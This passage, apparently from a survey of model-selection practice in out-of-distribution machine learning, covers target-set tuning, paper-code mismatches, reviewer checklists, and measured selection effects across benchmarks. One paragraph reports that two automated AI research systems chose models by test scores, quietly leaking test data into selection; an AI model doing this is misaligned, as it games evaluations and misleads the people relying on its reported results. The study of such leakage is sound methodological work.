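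Both mechanisms also need someone to withhold the labels, but anyone can download the PACS labels or build Colored MNIST. Even a perfect mechanism of this type would protect only against luck. If a researcher submitted the color model and then the shape model, the Ladder would publish the second score because it is 65 points better. Thresholdout would report roughly 10% and 75%. Both answers would be accurate, and the researcher would learn from them not to rely on color.

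## Finding target tuning that a paper does not report

A results table looks the same whether or not the researchers used target labels to choose the model. Readers can often find out by comparing the paper's account of selection with its code. The comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Case | Rule stated in the paper | Rule in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Selection on target labels | The same, if the code is public |
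| Disclosed only in code | None | Selection on target labels |
| Unstated | None | Unknown, because the code is missing or leaves selection out |
| Contradicted by the code | A rule that needs no target labels | Selection on target labels |

*Moment Alignment* (2025) fully discloses its model selection. It gives oracle results in the main text and training-domain validation results in an appendix. It favors the oracle results on the grounds that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) names its oracle rule in an appendix, so a reader who checks only the results tables could miss it.

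A contradiction between paper and code is the most serious case, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a collection of such mismatches, points out that one person may write the paper and another the code, or that researchers may change the code without updating the paper.

### How often papers state their rule

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) provides the closest thing to a count of unreported target tuning. Unsupervised domain adaptation methods are not supposed to use target labels. The paper audited 49 papers from major conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 30 had code that selected models using all the target labels.

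Only 11 of the 35 papers named a selection rule, and the code matched the stated rule in two of them. Both said they used labels for part of the target data. Another six papers named rules that work without target labels, but the code for five of them used those labels.

The other 24 papers named no rule. At least 22 of them must have used all the target labels, because at most eight of the 11 papers that named a rule can be among the 30. "Disclosed only in code" was therefore by far the most common case. (The public code may differ from what the researchers ran, so a few papers could belong in another category.)

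No later audit seems to have repeated this count for out-of-distribution research. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found a similar omission in work on models that are adjusted to unlabeled target data during use. They cite 11 papers that list their final hyperparameters without explaining how they were chosen, and knew of only two papers that had selected hyperparameters without target labels.

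The largest recent survey of reporting, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), doesn't cover selection rules. It used language models to check 56,800 papers published at five conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers that link to their code rose from 13% to 69%, so readers can compare paper and code far more often. The survey also recorded whether each paper described its data splits and experimental setup, but a paper can describe its splits fully and still select on the test split.

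Reporting checklists, which four of the five conferences had introduced, had no measurable overall effect. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven kinds of documentation at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Documentation improved faster afterward in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

Choosing a model on the same data used to report its results is also common outside out-of-distribution research. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists widely used code that does this. The official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the validation images, which papers use as their test set because ImageNet's test labels are not public. The code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation images "test" in its output.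 Researchers who build on such code also use its selection rule unless they change it.

### A check for readers and reviewers

The steps below are ordered roughly from quickest to most laborious. The third column lists findings that settle whether target tuning occurred, and the fourth lists findings that only justify a closer look.

| Step | Look at | Proof | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stated selection rule, including appendices and captions | The paper names an oracle rule | The paper names no rule |
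| 2 | Whether a validation set exists | The paper reports tuning on the test set for lack of one | The paper reports a search but describes only training and test sets |
| 3 | The checkpoint reported | The code keeps the checkpoint with the best target accuracy, and the paper reports that accuracy | The code measures target accuracy throughout training |
| 4 | Settings that differ by target domain | None by itself | Settings differ between targets that share the same training data |
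| 5 | Oddly precise constants in the code | None by itself | A value with many digits and no explanation |
| 6 | Logs and selection scripts | The chosen model changes when only the target scores change | A script sorts runs by target accuracy |
| 7 | Baselines copied from other papers | The original paper used a different rule, so the comparison is unmatched | The original paper names no rule |

If a paper states an honest selection rule, that is a reason to expect honest selection, but the audit by Musgrave and colleagues shows why a reviewer should still check the code. A missing validation set is also inconclusive, because the researchers could have taken every setting from earlier work and done no tuning themselves. If the paper reports a search, however, the candidates needed scores, and with no other data available these probably came from the test set.

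Checkpoint selection is easy to overlook because many people don't think of it as tuning. *Position* (2026), a paper about making published results easier to verify, lists early stopping on the target set as a common bad practice in supposedly unsupervised domain adaptation. It also suggests that picking the best checkpoint from several training attempts may explain some results that nobody can reproduce. Recording target accuracy during training, as DomainBed does, is harmless if nobody uses it to select a model.

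Settings that differ by target domain are often innocent. In a benchmark that leaves out one domain at a time, each target comes with different training domains, so an honest search can easily pick a different learning rate for each. The differences are more suspicious when the training data stay the same and only the target changes. An honest rule then has the same information every time, and only random variation in the search can change its choice. (Methods that train on unlabeled target data are an exception, because those data differ between targets.)

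A precise constant usually comes from a random search. If the paper mentions no search, the constant is good evidence that somebody ran one, but it does not show which data was used to score the candidates. The researchers may also have copied the constant, as others did with the IRM penalty weight when developing later methods, so a reviewer needs to trace it to its first use and apply the same checks there.

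Logs allow the most direct test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, developed one for two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them:

1. Take five candidates whose training, validation and test scores all rank them in the same order.
2. Reverse the test scores, so that the best candidate gets the worst one, and leave the other scores alone.
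3. Run the selection again and see whether the choice changes.

Selection that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate both times. Both systems instead favored candidates with strong test scores, even when their training and validation scores were weak. A reviewer who has the saved scores and selection script from a human-written project can run the same check on it, using target accuracy as the test score.

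Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help. A language model that looked for four kinds of flaw, including this one, classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

Automatic comparison of papers and code is useful but misses many mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 language models on 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, and the best models found 46.7% of them. Newer models may do better. The models had particular trouble with steps that appear in the code but not in the paper, such as undisclosed target selection. *Dude* (2026) explains part of the difficulty by noting that a search that starts from the paper's claims cannot find something the paper never mentions. A reviewer should therefore also start from the code, find the line that selects a model, and check whether the paper reports that selection rule.

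Copied baselines matter because mixing selection rules can change which method appears to be best. Fregonara and colleagues tested this with 36,000 models, covering eight networks on each of five datasets. When they tuned one network on the test set and the others on validation data, that network moved ahead of at least one other in 18 of 40 cases. When they tuned all the networks on the test set, only two of 40 changed rank. Their training and test data came from the same source, so these changes mostly reflect luck with the test examples. Mixing rules could have a larger effect when the test data come from a new domain, because tuning on the test set can also fit the model to that domain.

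### The visual question answering case

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image by picking from a list of more than a thousand answers. Some answers are easy to guess without the image. For example, most questions about whether something is in the image have the answer "yes".

The benchmark VQA-CP (for "changing priors") penalizes such guessing. It is a new split of an existing dataset, VQA v2. Questions with the same first few words and the same answer were grouped together, and whole groups were randomly assigned to the training set or the test set. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in training tends to be rare for that type in the test set.

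VQA-CP has no official validation set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that researchers had used the test set to choose models for almost all published methods. Some recognized the problem but said they had no alternative, because questions held out from the training set would not reflect the test set's different distribution of answers.

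Teney and colleagues followed the same practice on purpose to see what it could produce. They trained a standard network with a simple extra penalty:

$$\min_f \; \sum_i \ell\big(f(q_i, v_i),\, a_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i P_f\big(a_i \mid q_i, \tilde v_i\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for question $q_i$, image $v_i$ and correct answer $a_i$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes $P_f$, the probability the network gives to the correct answer when the image is replaced with an unrelated one, $\tilde v_i$. This probability is high when the network can guess the answer from the question alone, so the penalty discourages guessing.

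For each network, they reported the epoch (pass through the training data) with the highest test accuracy. They also held out 8,000 training questions to measure how well the same network did on familiar data. The table also includes two methods that don't use the image. "Random guessing" draws each answer as often as it occurred in training for that type of question. "Inverted guessing" favors the answers that were rare.

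| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| Penalty, weight 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.2% |
| Penalty, weight 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 57.2% |
| Random guessing | 37.6% | 10.4% | 25.9% | 2.6% | 32.0% |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

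With a weight of 12, the network's test accuracy was 16.6 points higher than the standard network's and exceeded all nine published methods in the comparison, the best of which reached 52.0%. But its accuracy on the held-out training questions was 10.5 points lower. If Teney and colleagues had chosen among the three networks by accuracy on those questions, they would have picked the standard one and reported 38.8%.

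Most of the gain came from questions that a model can answer by favoring answers that were less common in the training data. Inverted guessing scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, about the same as the network with weight 12 and higher than any of the published methods. On "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, the network with weight 12 gained only 0.2 points.

Teney and colleagues found a small improvement on these harder questions when they trained on them alone. The best weight, 4, raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0%. All nine nonzero weights they tried beat the standard network, so a single lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gain. But accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 2.3 points, slightly more than test accuracy rose.

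Researchers had a check that should have revealed such losses, but they ran it on a different network. To see whether a method still worked on familiar data, they usually retrained it on VQA v2 and tested it there. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common.

Inverted guessing loses very little accuracy when the answers are balanced. If 90% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes", it answers "yes" only 10% of the time. If half are "yes", it answers "yes" half the time, exactly like random guessing. The two methods therefore scored almost the same on the yes/no questions of VQA v2, at 64.1% and 65.6%, although their scores on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP differed by 57 points.

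The penalty behaved the same way. At weight 5, the network trained on VQA-CP lost 5.5 points on familiar data, but the copy retrained on VQA v2 lost only 0.7. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained network on both held-out training questions and the test set, and concentrating on "other" questions, where guessing rarely works.

Some later papers still present results in the old way. *QIRL* (2025) reports accuracy on the VQA-CP test set alongside accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the VQA-CP datasets the main benchmarks for bias in this field, and its table of dataset sizes lists only training and test sets. These hints justify checking the code, but they don't prove that models were selected on the test set.

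Knowledge of the test set also shaped the design of the methods. Teney and colleagues found that most of the methods relied on knowing that answers would change according to a question's first words. One used the question-type labels that the benchmark's creators had used to make the split. A reviewer who examined only the selection script would miss this reliance on knowledge of the test set.

### Leaks that survive honest selection

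Researchers can also follow a selection rule that excludes target data and still benefit from earlier results on the target domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen under the DomainBed procedure through the hyperparameter search ranges and through pretraining.

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also warned that earlier target results can lead researchers to narrow the search ranges, so that even selection without target data is made from mostly good candidates. The best evidence that this did not happen is a reason for each range that does not depend on target results. Yu and colleagues, for example, lowered the range for one method's penalty weight from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because the method's training loss would not fall otherwise.

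They did not measure how often researchers narrow ranges in this way, but they tested a way to limit the benefit. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds and conditions. Each dataset has six domains. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, using oracle selection to choose a single setting for one, two or all three test domains. The table shows the gain over honest selection, in percentage points.

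| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When one setting was used for three test domains together, between about a fifth and two thirds of the gain remained. Some fall was expected, because one setting for several domains can never beat the best setting for each. Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on several domains, which reduces but does not eliminate what a researcher can gain from knowledge of the target.

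Researchers can use target results to adjust the selection rule as well as the ranges. Zaveri first tried a rule that gave equal weight to a model's average and lowest accuracy on left-out training domains. On PACS, it did 0.12 points worse than training-domain validation. After seeing the results, Zaveri put more weight on the average, and the new version did 0.31 points better. The rule used no target data in any single run, so a paper that reported only the second version on PACS would have passed every check in the table above. But on a product-review dataset, the new version did 0.41 points worse than training-domain validation. Zaveri labeled the reweighting as exploratory.

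Pretraining can leak information about the target domain even without tuning. Most methods start from a network trained on ImageNet's photographs and their category labels. If the target domain also consists of ordinary photographs, the network has already been trained on similar labeled data.

To look for this, Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained either only its last layer or the whole network. Training only the last layer relies more on the pretraining, while training the whole network makes more use of the training domains. They also measured how much each target differs from ImageNet, using a standard distance that is larger when two sets of images look less alike.

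| Target domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training only the last layer did better than training the whole network on the three targets closest to ImageNet and much worse on the most distant ones. Accuracy on the close targets therefore seems to depend more on pretraining than on what the model learns from the training domains. Yu and colleagues also discuss another possible explanation, that training the whole network damages features that were already good. Either way, a method could score well on the close targets just by preserving the pretrained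 features.

Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without category labels. With one self-supervised method, MoCo-v2, training only the last layer no longer had an advantage on Office-Home. It averaged 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for training the whole network. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but the evidence is not conclusive. Last-layer accuracy was 67.9% with ordinary pretraining, and it may have fallen because features learned without labels are less suited to last-layer training.

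They then reran ten methods with self-supervised pretraining, and with two test domains at a time on the two larger datasets. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, stayed first. Fishr fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2, below ERM, and RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh to second.

These changes in rank are weaker evidence of leakage than they look. Fourth and tenth place were only 1.4 points apart with MoCo-v2, so a small change in accuracy could move a method several places. The old ranking also took the results for Fishr and SWAD from their own papers and the rest from DomainBed's leaderboard. Part of Fishr's fall may therefore come from rerunning all the methods under one procedure.

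Readers can look for a pretraining leak only if they know what data the network was pretrained on. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) reports that the maintainers of MassSpecGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules, now require each new leaderboard entry to include its code and a description of its pretraining data, data filtering and evaluation procedure.

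## The size of the selection effect with group labels, unlabeled target data and test-time adaptation

Many training methods are meant to work without a certain kind of label. If researchers use those labels to choose the settings, the published accuracy still depends on the labels. Several studies have repeated the selection without them and measured how much accuracy the methods lose.

| Setting | What the method is supposed to do without | What selection has often used |
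|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with a misleading correlation | Labels for the groups in the training data | Group labels on validation data |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labels from the target domain | Labels from the target domain |
| Test-time adaptation | Labels for the data it adapts to | Labels for the same data |
| Clinical data from several sites | All data from the target site | Data from the training sites, or from one extra site |

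Unlike the other studies, the clinical study compares two selection rules that do not use target data, so it measures how much the choice between such rules matters.

### Group labels on validation data

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, usually used to train models to predict whether a person has blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, so a network can learn to rely on gender. Researchers divide such data into groups, each a combination of a class and an attribute (blond men, for example), and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. This worst-group accuracy serves as the target accuracy.

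Some methods need a group label for every training image, and these labels are expensive. Others, such as JTT ("Just Train Twice"), try to do without them. JTT trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the images the first got wrong appear many times. Those images tend to be the ones that break the correlation, so JTT can find them without group labels. But researchers have usually chosen its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images that do have group labels.

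Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much using group labels for model selection affects worst-group accuracy. They trained seven methods on CelebA and three other datasets, with 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset. They selected the setting and stopping point once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Group DRO, the most elaborate of the seven methods, puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

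| Method | Group labels in training | Selected with group labels | Selected without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

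Group labels helped more when used for selection than for training. ERM with group labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%, higher than any of the three methods that used them for training but not for selection.

JTT's lead over ERM also disappeared, falling from 0.6 points when both methods had group labels for selection to −3.5 points when neither did. A paper that tuned JTT with group labels and ERM without them would report a lead of 16.2 points. By the formula used earlier for DomainBed, that lead is the sum of an honest gain of −3.5 points, ERM's own gap of 15.6 and an extra gap of 4.1.

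Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because the worst group is small. CelebA's training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men. If the validation set has a similar mix, a model can misclassify every blond man and lose less than one point of average accuracy.

Some published tables compare a method selected with group labels to one selected without them. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) collects CelebA results from earlier papers. One of its tables lists JTT at 81.5%, selected with group labels, and ERM at 47.7%, selected without them. A second table, for selection without group labels, lists JTT at 40.6% and ERM again at 47.7%. When Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to select both methods, ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA and JTT 75.6%, a difference smaller than the 7.7-point standard deviation of the JTT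 runs. So JTT does not clearly beat ERM on this dataset under either rule, despite its 33.8-point lead in the first table.

The 40.6% figure needs some caution. Selection by average accuracy should have found a model with a clearly higher average, but JTT's average accuracy is almost the same in the two tables (88.1% and 88.0%), so the two figures may not come from the same search. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a separate benchmark, still supports the direction of the result, with 48.3% for JTT and 57.6% for ERM on CelebA without group labels.

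#### Cheaper substitutes for group labels

Yang and colleagues also found that most of the loss is avoidable. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that stopped each run at its best worst-group test accuracy. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

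| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the model's worst class, so it needs only class labels. It works partly because the rare group usually belongs to a rare class. Blond men are 0.9% of all CelebA training images but 5.7% of the blond ones, so mistakes on them count more than six times as much in blond-class accuracy as in overall accuracy. A model also can't score well just by favoring the larger class.

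The loss from using overall accuracy was small on MetaShift, probably because its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images. The smallest group in CheXpert makes up only 0.3%, so accuracy on that group barely affects overall accuracy.

Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the missing groups. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) trains a deliberately biased classifier and sorts the validation images by their true label and by that classifier's prediction. Images on which the two disagree stand in for the rare groups, and the selection rule gives every combination equal weight:

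$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\text{accuracy on images with label } y \text{ and biased prediction } b$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, infer separate environments from the validation data and use the worst accuracy among them. They report near-optimal worst-group accuracy.

The cleanest test of such a rule keeps the training fixed, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* reports one. Its method, CoBalT, groups training images by visual concepts that it finds without labels, then samples the groups evenly. On CelebA it reached 88.0% when early stopping used human group labels, 89.2% when it used inferred groups and 81.1% when it used average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the results were 90.6%,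 89.0% and 90.6% in the same order. Replacing human group labels with average accuracy therefore lost about 7 points on CelebA, much less than Idrissi and colleagues found for most methods, and nothing on Waterbirds, so a method that already balances the groups well seems to depend less on selection.

Selection with group labels is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including for methods designed to work without group labels. The paper discloses this and applies the same rule to all methods, but its results don't show how well the label-free methods would perform if their checkpoints were chosen without group labels.

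Group labels are not enough if there are too few of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets with only two examples per minority group, and gives this as the most likely reason for some erratic results. With two examples, measured accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 100% more than a third of the time.

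### Target labels in unsupervised domain adaptation

Musgrave and colleagues, whose audit found selection on target labels in most of the public code, also ran a large experiment that shows how much those labels contribute.

They first kept the oracle and improved the baseline, the adversarial method DANN. They implemented algorithms from 20 papers and tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each of 19 tasks. In papers from 2021, the best method beat DANN by an average of 15.7 points on the Office31 task where the lead was largest, and by 20.3 points on the corresponding Office-Home task. (Both datasets contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources.) In the rerun, the largest leads were 5.6 points on Office31 and 7.9 on Office-Home. More than half of the published lead therefore disappeared even though they still used target labels for selection, probably in large part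 because the older papers had not tuned DANN as thoroughly.

Musgrave and colleagues then replaced the oracle with three validators that use no target labels:

- IM prefers models that make confident predictions on individual images but use all the classes about equally often.
- DEV estimates the error on the target from labeled images of the source (training) domain, giving more weight to those that look like target images.
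- SND prefers models whose features place target images close to many others.

Higher SND scores seemed to go with lower accuracy, so they also tested SND with its ranking reversed. They discarded any model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted model's, and let each validator choose among all the remaining algorithms, settings and checkpoints. Averaging their results over 11 tasks gives the following target accuracies. The oracle column varies slightly because the searches were separate.

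| Validator | Model it chose | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|
| IM | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| SND reversed | 63.8% | 82.2% |

Even the best validator lost 13.9 points, about twice the largest leads over DANN in the rerun. IM lost 41.1 points on one task, which adapts a network from ordinary to altered digits. Without that task, its average loss was still 11.2 points.

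The models selected with SND were no more accurate than random guessing, scoring 3.2% on Office31, which has 31 classes, and 1.5% on Office-Home, which has 65. A network that maps all target images to nearly the same point gets a high SND score because each image is close to all the others, even though the network can't distinguish the classes.

Without target labels for selection, adaptation may even have been worse than no adaptation. On Office31, the models selected with IM averaged 77.8%, whereas the unadapted network averaged 81.3%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different parts of the target data, but in the rerun, results on such parts differed by only one or two percentage points.

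The loss was smaller when the researcher had already picked the algorithm and the validator chose only its settings and checkpoint. With IM as the validator, DANN lost an average of 9.3 points, and BSP, which penalizes large singular values in the network's features, lost 1.2. Under oracle selection, DANN led BSP by 4.2 points on Office31. BSP would lead if the average losses held there, but that is uncertain because the losses vary a lot from task to task.

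Newer benchmarks also find effects, of differing sizes. In *SKADA-Bench* (2024), which covers several kinds of data, 11 adaptation methods ranked above plain source training when the researchers selected on target labels, and nine did under a realistic rule. The 2026 study of medical images described earlier found an average loss of 6.4 points with its best validator, about half the loss Musgrave and colleagues measured for IM.

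*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) argues that anyone who has target labels should train on them instead of using them for selection, which would normally raise accuracy further. By this argument, an oracle result in unsupervised adaptation describes a situation that shouldn't arise, where someone has enough target labels to tune a method but doesn't train on them.

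### Learning rates and step counts in test-time adaptation

A test-time adaptation method updates the network on unlabeled images as they arrive, and classifies them. The learning rate strongly affects the outcome, because too large an update can ruin the network and there are no labels with which to detect the damage.

Cygert and colleagues compared oracle selection with label-free rules for seven methods on five datasets. One rule picks the settings with the highest accuracy on source data after adaptation, another takes the settings that worked best on a different benchmark, and a third picks the settings that give the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions. They also tried selecting settings with 100 labeled target images.

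The next table shows results for four methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. TENT updates the network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. EATA does the same but skips unreliable and redundant images and limits changes to important weights. AdaContrast trains all the weights to give consistent features for altered copies of an image. MEMO adapts the network to one image at a time and resets it after each one. Without adaptation, the network scores 18.0%.

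| Method | Oracle | Source accuracy | Settings from another dataset | Lowest entropy | 100 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 32.3% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| TENT | 31.4% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 30.3% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 23.6% |

EATA ranks first under oracle selection, but with settings from another dataset it ranks last and does worse than no adaptation. Part of its lead under oracle selection may come from a larger search, which covered 16 settings compared with TENT's eight.

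Selecting settings by lowest entropy made both EATA and TENT, which minimize entropy, perform very badly. The surest way to reach low entropy is to predict the same class for every input with high confidence, so selecting by the quantity a method already optimizes favors the settings that fail most badly.

MEMO lost at most 2.5 points under these rules. It returns to the original network after every image, so the damage from a bad setting cannot accumulate. However, it is about ten times slower than the other methods.

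Selection with 100 labels came within a point of the oracle in most of the experiments. This seems to conflict with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that a few labeled examples gave an unacceptably noisy choice. The results probably differ because the candidates here vary much more in accuracy. An accuracy near 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is too large to separate two good settings but small enough to identify one that has collapsed to 2%. EATA, whose accuracy could drop the most from a poor choice, was still 3.7 points below the oracle.

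A setting that is safe on a short stream may fail on a longer one. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images, small photographs with the same kinds of damage, ten times in a row. TENT's accuracy dropped to 28.7% with settings from another dataset, while the oracle's settings gave 60.4%. On the ordinary stream, the two had differed by only 0.6 points (59.6% and 60.2%). A selection rule therefore has to be tested on a stream that matches the intended use in length as well as content.

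Studies from 2025 and 2026 report the same sensitivity. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examines methods that adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard, the TPT method scored 52.7% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 47.4% with a learning rate of 0.05. Going from one step per image to 20 added 4.1 points but increased the running time from 26 minutes to more than six and a half hours. A researcher who looked at test accuracy before fixing the learning rate and the number of steps could gain several points without improving the method. TPS, another method in the study, gained less than 0.8 points after its first step, so tuning the number of steps matters less for it.

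*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes IT, a modification to existing methods whose advantage over the originals depended on how learning rates were selected. With learning rates tuned on a long version of ImageNet-C and then used on all the datasets, the modified versions of AdaContrast and RoTTA consistently beat the originals. With oracle selection for each dataset, the modified AdaContrast kept its lead, but the modified RoTTA did about as well as the original. Part of the modification's benefit is therefore that it works without careful tuning, which an oracle comparison does not show.

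Tuning on a related benchmark does not always help either. CoTTA, another method in the study, did better with its default learning rate than with one tuned on ImageNet-C. In medical image segmentation, where a network outlines organs or tumors, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency vary too much between hospitals to be reliable for tuning.

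### Two honest rules on clinical data

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested eight training methods on hospital data. They selected models without using the target, either by performance on held-out patients from the training sites or by performance on a separate validation site. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the sites were regions of the United States. For chest X-rays, they were four public collections, and the target was the only one from outside the United States.

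They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Besides the original data, they tested versions of the mortality task with an added misleading feature. This feature is a copy of the correct answer, except that it is wrong for 50% of patients at the validation site and 90% at the target. The table gives its average error rate over the three training regions.

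| Task | ERM, training sites | ERM, validation site | IRM, training sites | IRM, validation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, original data | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia, original data | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Mortality, feature wrong for 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| Mortality, feature wrong for 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Mortality, feature wrong for 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

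On the original data, the separate site gave slightly lower scores. The mortality task is a weak test because there was little shift to overcome. ERM did as well on the target region as a network trained on that region's own patients. The pneumonia task has a clear shift, since a network trained on the target collection reached 0.841, compared with 0.718 for ERM trained on the other sites. Yet the choice of selection rule changed ERM's score by only 0.021.

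The selection rule mattered a great deal when the added feature nearly always predicted the label correctly in training. Selection on the training sites favored models that relied on the feature, and they did far worse than chance on the target. At the validation site the feature carried no information, so models that relied on it scored poorly and were not selected. This is the same arrangement discussed earlier for Colored MNIST. Zhang and colleagues set up their experiment this way on purpose and note that the improvement is to be expected.

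But the better selection rule raised both methods by similar amounts, ERM by 0.373 and IRM by 0.386, so IRM's lead grew only from 0.042 to 0.055. ERM's standard deviation across five repetitions was 0.087, which makes the standard error of that lead about 0.04. The selection effect was very large, but these results give little reason to prefer one training method over the other.

### Where the ranking changes

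The ranking of methods changes when the gaps between them are small and some lose much more than others without group labels. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the seven methods were within 10.9 points of each other when selected with group labels, but selecting without those labels lowered their scores by 10.4 to 24.4 points.

The next table shows how one method's lead over another, in percentage points, depends on the selection rule. For test-time adaptation, it gives two label-free rules (selecting by source accuracy and using settings from another dataset).

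| Comparison | Lead with group or target labels | Lead without them |
|---|---|---|
| JTT over ERM, four datasets | 0.6 | −3.5 |
| Group DRO over subsampling groups, four datasets | 1.7 | −2.8 |
| EATA over TENT, ImageNet-C | 4.6 | 0.9 or −16.5 |
| EATA over TENT, ImageNet-R | 4.2 | −0.3 or 4.2 |
| EATA over TENT, CIFAR-100-C | 2.3 | 1.9 or 2.3 |

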